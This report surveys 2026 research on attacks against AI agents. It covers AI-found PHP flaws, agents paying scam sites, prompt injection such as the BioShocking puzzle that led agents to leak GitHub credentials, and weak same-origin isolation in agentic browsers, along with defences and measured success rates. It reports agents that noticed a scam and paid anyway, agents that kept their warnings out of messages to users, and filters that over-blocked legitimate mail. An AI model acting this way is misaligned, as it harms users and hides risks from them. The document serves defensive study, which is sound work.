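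By September, a model on general release could do such work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse for this reason, and how much Astra helps attackers will depend partly on how well those protections work.

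### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Nearly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). An attacker who exploited flaws in PHP could take over a site and alter its pages, so even an agent that visited only reputable sites could read the attacker's content. This risk is separate from the risk of decoding media files.

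The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the problem to 2024, when a developer fixing something else noticed signs that PHP could mishandle its memory when it ran out of space. Nobody could show how an attacker would use this. The security team also struggled to choose a fix, because the options risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash servers, or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

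In August 2026 the security company Calif showed that the old problem let a stranger run code on a server. Calif was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit PHP for an OpenAI programme. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause on the same day. Google's security company Wiz, working independently with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, reported it 13 days later (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Since separate teams found the same flaw within two weeks, attackers with similar models might have found it too.

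Calif was cautious about crediting the models. It had used only generally available ones, without special tools, and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but only the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz made the full impact clear.

The defenders now had to prepare a fix in secret. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination in which Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. The largest web hosts were to receive the fixes first. Two days before the planned release, the catalogue numbers of two critical flaws began circulating online. PHP published the fixes the next day, 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Officials from the United States to Japan urged companies to patch or consider taking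 their sites down, and Wikipedia took some services offline.

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October, before the patches were released, and that mass activity began soon after the release. Successful break-ins appear to have been much rarer. In late October the security analyst Sanabria knew of attacks on decoy servers but had seen no evidence of breaches, and judged that the exploits then circulating in public didn't work. SC Media UK's headline gave a similar assessment: *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

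Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives much of the credit to the coordinated secrecy and some to luck. Sabin calls the flaws easy to exploit but also quotes Wiz's finding that an attack required "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". The failure of the public exploits supports Wiz's finding. Whittaker infers that the early attackers were highly skilled and had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. It is unknown whether AI helped them.

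By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known breaches can't settle that question, because the rush to patch may have prevented others. The danger also continued after the first release. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* fixes for seven more critical problems, one of which was an incomplete repair of the October flaws. Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP when the first fixes came out, and Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside home routers and network storage devices.

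AI had sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Between July and October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check reports and group those with a common cause, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. Whittaker notes that reports keep increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same.

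## Can agents be phished and tricked as people can?

An agent on a fully patched machine can still be tricked into paying a fake hotel. Agents fall for scams written for people, and for some that most people would probably spot easily. In recent tests, they have often noted that something was wrong and then gone ahead anyway.

### A false belief or a false instruction

An attacker can mislead an agent by giving it a false belief or an instruction that didn't come from the user. Suppose the booking agent lands on a copy of a hotel's website. The page shows rooms, prices and a payment form, with no requests that a real hotel wouldn't make. If the agent pays, it is doing what the user requested, and its only mistake is about who owns the site. A prompt injection on the real hotel's page can mislead the agent even if it has all the facts right, because it treats the attacker's text as an instruction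 to follow.

Meller (2026) makes the same distinction in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*. 1Password, a password manager company, built 30 workplace scenarios to test agents. In most of them, the model faithfully follows a user request that leads somewhere dangerous.

A filter for prompt injection looks for text meant to give the model orders, and the fake hotel page has none. Catching the page would require knowing that the hotel doesn't own that web address, which the filter can't determine from the text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes this point about filters in general, saying that when an attack is well developed, detecting malicious input becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages leaves the same gap, because the agent could ignore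 every instruction on the fake page and still pay.

Many attacks mix the two methods. OpenAI describes a 2025 email that looked like a routine message about staff changes. It told the assistant to send an employee's details to an outside address, and falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission. The attack worked in 50% of tests when the user made one particular request. OpenAI finds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

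The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams against people misleading. A fake shop can fool a person and an agent for the same reason, so the comparison works well for false beliefs. It works less well for instructions planted in web content, because a person who reads a hotel review rarely mistakes it for a message from their boss.

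### The demonstrations of 2025

Li, Zhou and colleagues built a website with a credit card form to advertise a refrigerator that didn't exist, and wrote Reddit posts that sent agents there (*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, February 2025). Anthropic's Computer Use, an early agent, gave away card numbers and addresses in all 10 trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post. When the researchers gave it the link directly, the attack failed all 10 times.

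Li and colleagues conclude that agents trust established platforms too much. That may be right, but the Reddit post also contained an instruction to visit the site, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the instruction. The simplest posts, with no pictures and little justification, worked best, which suggests that the instruction accounted for much of the effect.

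Guardio's *Scamlexity*, which The Hacker News' *Experts Find AI Browsers Can Be Tricked* (2025) covered that August, tested something closer to ordinary fraud. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, asked Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. On some runs Comet filled in the saved address and card number and placed the order without asking. On others it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio doesn't say how many runs went each way. According to iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, Comet is supposed to refuse to enter payment details or complete purchases. If so, Perplexity's existing restriction failed on the runs where Comet placed the order.

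Guardio also sent Comet an email that claimed to come from an investment manager at the American bank Wells Fargo. The email linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet opened the page and helped the user fill in the login form. In a third test, hidden text on a fake "prove you are human" page got Comet to click a button that downloaded a file, harmless in this case. In a follow-up, *AgenticBlabbering*, Guardio automatically revised a phishing page until it fooled Comet, which took under four minutes.

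### How often scams work

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how often web pages could trick five open-source browser agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote 500 tasks in which an agent was shopping, applying for a job, planning a trip, filling in a survey or answering email. Each page included an extra request, for instance for a card number, a download or camera access, backed by a familiar persuasive device such as a forged identity or a deadline. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, with rates for individual agents between 63% and 72%.

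The agents were tricked most often when the harmful action looked like part of the job. Attacks succeeded 81% of the time when the action matched the user's goal and only the page's claims were false, compared with about 54% when the action contradicted the goal. Wu, Hong and colleagues found that the overall rate was somewhat lower on copies of 26 real websites, mostly because the agents struggled to operate the more complicated pages.

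The team also built a safeguard called SUPERVISOR, which examines each action before the browser performs it. It compares claims on the page with facts the agent received at the start, such as an employer's real email address. It also works out from the user's request which actions and personal information the task needs, and blocks anything beyond that. SUPERVISOR cut the attack success rate by 78% on average, although about 17% of attacks still succeeded in a sample of 100 tasks. The agents ran 7.7% slower, and their completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 82% to 79%.

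These results probably overstate how well SUPERVISOR works. In one of its successes, the agent had been told that the real job application required no sensitive information, so a request for an ID number contradicted what it knew. Few users would think to mention this. The safeguard also let through some requests for private information when the user had only asked the agent to complete a form. The researchers didn't test it against attackers who adapted to it.

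Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more realistic fraud in *ScamWorld*. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, along with 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They made sure every scam site showed some sign of the fraud before the last step, adding one themselves on about half. An agent counted as deceived if it took that last step, such as making the payment. GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived on 11% of the scam sites and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 35%, with four other models in between.

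Agents were much more likely to pay than to reveal secrets. They complied with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The GPT-4o agents had also complied less often with requests for sensitive data than with other requests, though they still did so 56% of the time. Developers have probably trained models more to protect secrets than to question requests for payment.

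Browser warnings don't make up for this. Wu, Liu and colleagues cite a finding that Google Safe Browsing, which warns Chrome users about dangerous sites, flags fewer than one in five phishing sites and takes an average of four and a half days to do so.

### Noticing the scam and paying anyway

In 45% of the *ScamWorld* runs that ended in deception, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before taking the last step. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private landlord, then sent it even though the site stated that it wouldn't count towards the rent. Another paid a 200-rouble fee to release a 100-rouble bonus.

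When the researchers asked the same models whether each site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them. This suggests that the agents had most of the knowledge they needed to spot the scams. It doesn't prove that they had recognised them while working, because the question may have made the models more suspicious.

Agents that voiced a concern but still went ahead usually cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. The user in Porto meant €120 a night as a maximum, but an agent might read it as permission for any charge within that amount. Other agents given similar requests stopped, reasoning that the user had never agreed to the site's terms.

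Meller found that Claude Opus 4.6, the safest of the eight models in 1Password's test, followed a link to a copy of a Microsoft login page, fetched the user's real password and submitted it. It then warned the user that the address looked like a phishing site. The models' safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%, and every model made at least one critical error in every run.

Reminders helped a great deal. Wu, Liu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some sites might be scams. Across three models, this lowered the deception rate by 24 percentage points and the completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real made almost no difference. 1Password gave the models it tested about 1,200 words of general security guidance, which raised every score to at least 95% and cut critical errors across all runs from 287 to 10.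 The company wrote both the guidance and the test, but the guidance mentions none of the test's scenarios.

Safety instructions had helped the GPT-4o agents much less, perhaps because newer models make better use of them. But none of these tests included an attacker who knew about the reminders.

### BioShocking

In June 2026 the security company LayerX published an attack it called BioShocking, after a video game whose main character accepts a false reality. A user asked an agent to solve a puzzle on a web page, and the puzzle rewarded wrong answers. Its last step took the agent into the user's work account on GitHub, where programmers store code. All six agents that LayerX tested in a controlled environment copied login credentials from the account and passed them to the attacker without objecting.

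| Tool | Maker | When LayerX reported it | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without acting |
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed the problem |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Tried to fix it, but the patch failed |

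Mascellino (2026) reports the same responses in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and asked the companies for comment. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* infers that most of the tools may still be vulnerable.

LayerX says the attack worked because the agents wrongly believed they were playing a game and stopped applying the rules they would follow in the real world. But the page also gave the agents instructions, and LayerX describes no test of the same instructions without the game. It also doesn't report how many attempts it made. The attack clearly worked on a range of products, but how much the game contributed is uncertain.

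LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before reading anything from a logged-in account. That would have interrupted this attack even if the model had treated the whole story as true.

### Tricks that training may have missed

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft Research looked for tricks that a human tester wouldn't think of. They had a language model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from Soviet history to the mathematics of neural networks and invent about 30,000 bargaining tactics. Some relied on imaginary treaties or made-up technical limits on what the buyer could pay. An agent running GPT-5 then used the tactics to buy coffee beans from another agent. The seller valued each bean at $4, so accepting less meant a loss.

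The models usually resisted standard tactics, such as an extreme opening offer or an appeal to authority, but whimsical tactics sometimes worked. As the seller, GPT-5 never lost money in 1,000 rounds against an ordinary buyer, but it lost money in 0.5% of rounds against the whimsical tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost money against them in 0.2% of rounds, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%.

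Huang and colleagues think the cause is a gap in training. Models learn from text about tricks that work on people, and the people who rate their answers and test their defences concentrate on threats they can imagine. An argument that no sensible person would accept therefore rarely comes up, and a model trained to be helpful may engage with it instead of dismissing it.

This is plausible, but the team hasn't yet shown that training on such tactics would close the gap. Qwen3-4B may also simply be bad at bargaining, since the researchers report results with an ordinary buyer only for GPT-5. For the two stronger models, one loss in 200 or 500 rounds is too rare to count as breaking them. Even that rate could matter to a shopper whose agent makes many purchases, especially if attackers reused the tactics that worked.

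*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six email agents on phishing emails from public collections, several of which date from the 2000s. The agents caught every email and complied with none. The researchers then used a program to revise new phishing emails according to how each agent responded. Agents running Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi-K2.5, Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 missed many of these, and the Qwen and Kimi agents often complied with them. Those running Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still did well.

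A general version of the attack, not tailored to any one agent, also worked on some of nine other agents. Four of the nine caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The batches of emails were small, and the researchers scored the actions the agents chose and the replies they drafted, but did not carry out the actions or send the replies.

These emails were plausible, and the most successful ones tended to read like the next step in work already under way. So if training has left models vulnerable to some messages, those probably include dull ones as well as bizarre ones. Models seem to have learned what a typical scam looks like, and a high score on old phishing emails is weak evidence of how they will handle a message that looks different.

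### What agents lack, and what they have

Guardio argues that agents lack people's instinctive scepticism, the unease they often feel about a message before they can explain why. The *ScamWorld* results support only part of that claim. Agents expressed doubts in nearly half of the runs in which they were deceived, but carried on anyway. They also seldom investigated, opening a page with the site's terms, reviews or contact details in only 13 of 492 such runs.

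In practice, it can be hard to distinguish structural weaknesses in agents from psychological ones. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that agents have only the structural kind, but their attacks borrowed from research on how to persuade people, and removing words such as "official" and "government" from the pages made the attacks noticeably less successful. Agents seem less susceptible to being rushed, as deadlines were the least effective of the five devices in that study. When Tan and colleagues rewrote their emails to rely on authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught all of them.

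Someone who has lost money to a fake shop will probably be more careful next time, whereas many agents start each task with no record of the last one. This probably makes agents easier to fool, but none of these studies tested whether remembering earlier scams would help. It might, because Comet refused to buy from Guardio's fake shop on one run and paid on another, so a scammer who fails once can try again. On the other hand, a developer can correct a model for all its users at once, and there is no equivalent for people.

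Agents have a clearer advantage in checking web addresses because they can inspect every link without getting tired, as a person would. In 1Password's test with the copied Microsoft login page, the models' average safety score rose from 13% without guidance to 100% with guidance that included working out who really controls an address before opening it.

Agents can still miss clues, and checking the address isn't always enough. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, with ten sets of standing instructions. When told to check whether the sender's domain (the part of an address that identifies its owner, such as example.com) matched the link's domain, GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of the phishing emails and blocked only 4% of the legitimate ones. But when the attacker used the same domain for both, the model caught only 30%.

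The rule also led GPT-4o-mini to block 72% of legitimate emails that linked to a different domain, as happens when a colleague shares a document through Google Docs. The model followed its instructions correctly, but they relied on a clue that the attacker could control. Narrow instructions can even prevent a model from using better judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95% of phishing emails on average under more general instructions, though it also blocked 81% of legitimate mail. Under the narrower instructions, it caught 75% of phishing emails.

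Many scams don't imitate a known company, so the web address offers few clues. Hiding the address from the agents in *ScamWorld* raised the deception rate by only about 2 percentage points. Checking the seller on other websites might have helped more, but when the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to do this, neither did so in 100 runs.

### Deceiving the user through the agent

An attacker can also use an agent to deceive the person it works for. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains hidden text. The summary might include a false alert that the user's bank has locked an account, along with a number to call. The alert would be in the assistant's own words, without the odd sender's address or clumsy layout that might have given it away. A rule that requires confirmation before payments or outgoing emails wouldn't apply,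 because the agent only wrote a summary.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks on several browser agents, some of which spread false information to users. In a milder example from OpenAI's *Prompt injections*, an attacker interferes with an agent's apartment search, and the agent recommends the wrong apartment. The user then makes the bad decision and may never learn that anyone interfered. These sources show that such attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often people act on what a deceived agent tells them.

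Scams can trick agents without hidden text. When Comet handled the fake Wells Fargo email, it listed the message as a task from the bank, opened the link and helped with the login, so the user never had to look at the sender's address. Guardio said Comet "vouched for" the phishing page. In 1Password's test, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a vacuum cleaner from a fake shop with the user's real card details, then congratulated the user on getting 80% off.

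An agent can also mislead its user by leaving something out. Wu, Liu and colleagues looked at 220 runs in which a deceived agent had noted a concern and also written a message with its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared only in the agent's reasoning, so a user who read just the messages would have had no warning.

Meller argues that an agent has to tell the person who authorises a login what it has noticed. The same applies to payments. A request to approve a €60 deposit for a room in Porto looks routine if the agent doesn't mention that the money will go to a stranger's personal account.

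## Does cross-site scripting return when an agent reads the page?

In the BioShocking attack, a puzzle on a website led agents to copy credentials from a GitHub account. A script on the puzzle page could not have done that, because the same-origin policy stops scripts on one website from reading another's data. Browsers have had this rule since 1995, and attackers have long used cross-site scripting to get round it. An agent that reads several sites and acts on all of them gives attackers another way to get round it, and the established defences mostly don't cover these attacks.

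### How the browser protects the bank's page

A user may be logged in to a bank in one tab and open a hostile page in another. The browser gives each page an origin, made up of the scheme (http or https), host name and port number in its address. Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so the http and https versions of a page have different origins, as do www.example.com and example.com.

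A script on the hostile page runs under that page's origin. It can make the browser request the user's account page from the bank. As PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains, the browser may attach the cookie that keeps the user logged in, and the bank's reply then contains the user's own data. The browser compares the two origins and, because they differ, blocks the script from reading the reply. The same check applies if the hostile page displays the bank's page in an iframe, or if the script tries to read the other tab.

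The policy restricts reading much more than sending. W3C's *Same-Origin Policy*, a page from the web's main standards body, notes that a ban on sending would also ban links between websites. So a hostile page may be able to make the browser send the bank an order to transfer money, even though the page can't read the reply. Websites need separate defences against this attack, which is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF).

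### Scripts that come from the bank itself

Cross-site scripting gets past this check because a script planted in the bank's own page has the bank's origin. The script can read the account and send the data to the attacker's server, since the policy allows sending. In persistent XSS, the website stores the script, as with the guest review on the booking site. In reflected XSS, the script arrives in a link that the victim clicks, and the website copies the script into the page it sends back. A results page that repeats the visitor's search term can have this flaw.

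The main defence against cross-site scripting is escaping. Before a website puts a visitor's text into a page, it replaces the characters that HTML uses to mark code with equivalents that the browser only displays. The browser then shows any script the visitor included instead of running it. Escaping is reliable when done correctly, because the rules of HTML define what counts as a script. But developers have to do it everywhere outside text enters a page, because attackers need only one omission.

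A content security policy is a backstop for those omissions. It specifies which scripts the browser may run, and the browser blocks the rest, including any that an attacker has planted. The policy offers little protection if it is too permissive.

Site isolation protects the boundary between websites against flaws in the browser. Chrome runs pages from different websites in separate processes, so an attacker who takes over one page's process can't simply read another website's data from the same memory. Site isolation doesn't prevent XSS on the bank's page, because the planted script runs in the bank's process.

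XSS persists despite all three. It ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it had the year before. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software flaws, based the ranking on 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). The remedy is well known, but each developer has to apply it separately, and new code keeps appearing.

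### A route the browser doesn't check

Suppose the user asks an agent to look up a payment on the bank's website and then answer a comment on Reddit. The text of the bank's page stays in the model's history, and the comment is added to the same history. If the comment contains an instruction to put the user's account details in the reply, the model may comply. The browser's origin checks don't prevent this, because they apply when a script requests another website's data, and no script has done so here. The browser just receives text for a comment box, much as if the user had typed it.

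Prompt injection is worse than XSS in one respect. An XSS attack on a bank requires a flaw in the bank's website, but an agent can carry data out of a bank whose website has no flaws, because the attacker's text can be on any page the agent reads later. Prompt injection is less dependable, though, because a model may ignore an instruction, while a browser runs every script that the rules permit.

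*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models comply with instructions planted in web pages. The test used imitations of ten kinds of website that hold private data, such as banks and pharmacies, and five where an attacker could plant text, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The agent did a harmless task on a private site, then another on a site with a planted instruction. ChatGPT Atlas running GPT-5.5 wrote the private data into the second site in about two-thirds of 150 runs. The rates were similar for Perplexity's Comet running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google Forms produced the most leaks, perhaps because forms are meant to collect personal details.

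Data sometimes passed from one website to another without any attacker. The researchers placed one website's page inside another's in an iframe, then asked the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to summarise everything it saw and type the summary into a box. The agent copied private data from the inner page every time. It never did this when it visited two clean websites one after the other.

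In January 2026, Trail of Bits matched its attacks on browser agents to older attacks on websites. It compared persistent XSS to a malicious direct message on Instagram, which led the agent to reveal contacts' names or parts of other messages when the user asked for a summary. It compared cross-site request forgery (CSRF) to an attack in which instructions on one website led the agent to collect data from another where the user was logged in. The agent's requests automatically carried the user's cookies. Another attack silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information.

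Trail of Bits blames a lack of isolation. Untrusted pages and private data end up in the same conversation, and the agent's tools can send out anything in it. The company also found that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. It doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders can't check which ones have improved.

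### Seven browsers, four of them exposed

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington name the products they tested. They assumed that attackers would sometimes get a prompt injection past the model, and asked what the browser would still prevent. In late January and early February 2026, they ran the latest versions of seven products on a Mac, using test websites they had made.

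| Product | Reads other sites' pages in an iframe? | Reads other sites' tabs? | Types into pages when the user asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, through auto browse |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
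| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data across websites, an attacker needs the agent to read another site's content and put it somewhere the attacker can see. The first four products in the table could do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft only on Atlas, using two versions of the attack. In one, a page took data from another website's page embedded in it. In the other, the embedded page took data from the page around it. The second is more worrying because a hostile advertisement on an email site would be in that position. The first is less so because websites with private data usually don't let other sites embed them in a way that shows it.

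The other three exposed products refused to follow instructions on a page, apparently because of how their developers had trained the models. But the researchers had tried only simple injections. They conclude that in such browsers, the barrier between websites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Some products could do extra damage if an injection succeeded. The Claude extension could run its own JavaScript in any page, and both it and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords masked as dots on the screen. Firefox AI Mode was the safest and the least useful. It gave the model only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it.

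Memory creates another problem, even when a page contains no instructions to the agent. Comet combined facts from several websites when it answered a question about past browsing. An agent that does this might recognise a phishing site during the visit, but later give the site's false phone number as the bank's real one.

The researchers describe the responses from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. Perplexity had not replied when the researchers wrote the paper, but it later declined the report, according to a University of Washington news article in which Kohlbrenner says "Browser agents aren't ready for the public." OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. That reason misses the purpose of the study, which was to learn what happens after an injection works. Other researchers have repeatedly shown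 that injections do work.

Agents can also weaken site isolation. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions. They considered an attacker who has already used a browser flaw to take over the process that displays a hostile page. Site isolation should confine that attacker to one website. In all nine products, the attacker could go on to give the agent commands or read its stored data, such as earlier conversations. The products didn't check that commands came from the user, and they gave the processes that display web pages too much access to stored data. Developers can correct both mistakes with ordinary code, and neither depends on how easily the model is deceived.

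### Cross-site prompting

If the agent in the Instagram attack had leaked the data through Instagram's own chat, isolating websites from each other would not have stopped it, because the message, the data and the chat all share an origin. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls attacks like this cross-site prompting. An attacker plants an instruction on a legitimate website, and the agent that reads it misuses the site's own features, for instance by posting the user's card details in a public reply.

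Their system, Prismata, sits between the browser and the agent. It divides each page by who wrote each part: the site's developers, its users, businesses that sell through it, or outsiders such as advertisers. It then gives the agent access only to what the user's task requires. An agent booking a room might be able to read guest reviews but not reply to them, and the button for changing the account password would not work.

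It is hard to tell who wrote each part of a web page. A language model can make a good guess from the page, but the page may contain text designed to fool it. Prismata therefore limits what the labelling model is given. When the model decides whether the agent may use a button, it is given only the user's request, the button, and the nested HTML elements that contain it, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision.

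A second procedure works down the tree from the top. When it reaches a section with a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything inside as user-generated before reading it. No element can receive more trust than the one that contains it, a restriction adapted from a 1977 model of data integrity. Ordinary code then removes or disables parts of the page according to the labels, and rejects any forbidden click.

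All this depends on how people usually build websites. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 pieces of outside content that language models had identified on real pages. Only 1.2% contained anything an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those cases, some sign that the content came from outsiders appeared first, so Prismata could have labelled it in time.

Villa and Tan tested Prismata against three kinds of malicious pop-up, using an agent running GPT-5.4-mini. The attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time without Prismata and 0.7% with it. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of its tasks with Prismata, compared with 4.5% without it, because the pop-ups rarely diverted it. When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the completion rate from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine completed tasks. It also raised the cost of running the models by almost half.

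Pop-ups are probably an easy case, since few tasks need them and Prismata can delete them. Another set of tests revealed little, because only one of 42 attacks succeeded even without protection. Prismata also works only on text, so it would miss an instruction in a picture. And it can't help when the attacker wants something the task already permits. For example, a fake review could persuade the agent to choose a bad hotel.

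Prismata doesn't replace the older defences either. Villa and Tan assume the website has already dealt with ordinary XSS. If an attacker's script can run with the site's privileges, it can act without going through the agent.

### Where the comparison with XSS breaks down

In both cross-site scripting and prompt injection, software treats an outsider's text as an instruction. Developers can prevent cross-site scripting by escaping a visitor's text, which means replacing certain characters so that the browser doesn't run the text as a script. This works because HTML's grammar determines what counts as a script. Ordinary language doesn't mark instructions in this way, so escaping has no equivalent for an agent. "Guests must confirm their arrival by email" may be a hotel's policy or the start of an attack. The agent may need to read that sentence, and no substitution of characters would make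 it safe while keeping its meaning.

In a December 2025 post, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the fix for SQL injection won't carry over to prompt injection. The warning rests on the same difference, and the post extends it to XSS. David C is also wary of filters that look for known malicious phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

Wang and colleagues found that more sophisticated filters are unreliable too. None of the five prompt injection detectors they tested had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. WebSentinel and WARD missed at most 2% of the pages with planted instructions but wrongly flagged between 6% and 47% of clean pages, depending on the website. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the attacks.

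The post's history of SQL injection is more doubtful. It describes the attack as now rarely seen in websites, but MITRE ranked it second that same month. The two claims aren't directly comparable, because MITRE counts recorded flaws in all kinds of software, not the share of websites affected. Still, SQL injection persists many years after a complete remedy became available, so a complete remedy for prompt injection, if anyone found one, might also take decades to spread.

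One reply to David C is that a browser can identify where a sentence came from without interpreting it. Every page has an origin, and an attacker can't change it by rewording the page. Trail of Bits proposes to extend the same-origin policy to agents on this basis. The browser would list the origin of every page or file that enters the conversation. With no origins on the list, the agent could send requests anywhere. With one, it could send them only to that website. With two or more, it could send none, because nobody could tell which source had influenced the model.

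This rule doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it is so strict that an agent that had compared rooms on two booking sites could not then book either room. Google's looser approach in Chrome limits the agent to a set of websites related to the task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome chooses those websites or whether an attacker could influence the choice.

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to make tracking more precise. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard checks whether the text derives from a different website and, if so, asks the user to approve it. When added to BrowserOS, it stopped every leak in the original tests, slowed the agent by 2% to 6%, and made no measurable difference to how many tasks the agent completed.

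However, a summary or calculation written by a model doesn't come with a record of its sources. SOPGuard has to prompt the model to list the sources it used, so an attacker can try to corrupt that list. When the researchers tried this, the number of leaks rose only slightly, but they accept that stronger attacks may be possible and that the method may not suit weaker models. The checks they describe also apply to text that the agent enters into a page, whereas Trail of Bits extracted data through the web addresses that agents opened. Finally, the user makes the final decision, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often overlook security warnings and tire of frequent permission requests.

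David C would probably agree with much of this reply, since the post recommends safeguards that don't involve a model. It also passes on a suggestion from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The remaining difficulty is that ordinary code can record what went into a model but can't determine which parts of it shaped the output. A designer can assume that everything did, as Trail of Bits proposes, but this blocks a lot of legitimate work. Or the designer can have the model identify the parts that did, as SOPGuard does, but the model will sometimes be wrong.

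## How often do attacks on current agents succeed?

Published success rates for prompt injection against recent models range from 0% to 100%, partly because some models and safeguards are much stronger than others. The rate also depends on how many tries the attackers had, how well they knew the target, and what the researchers counted as a success.

### Attempts and scenarios

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers a test of models that operate a browser. Anthropic prepared 129 scenarios that it had not used in training. In each one, the agent was certain to encounter an attack, and a program checked whether the attack achieved its goal. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, supplied the attacks, and each scenario allowed ten attempts.

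The table shows results for models that reasoned before acting. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, checks both what the agent reads and what it is about to do.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
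| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

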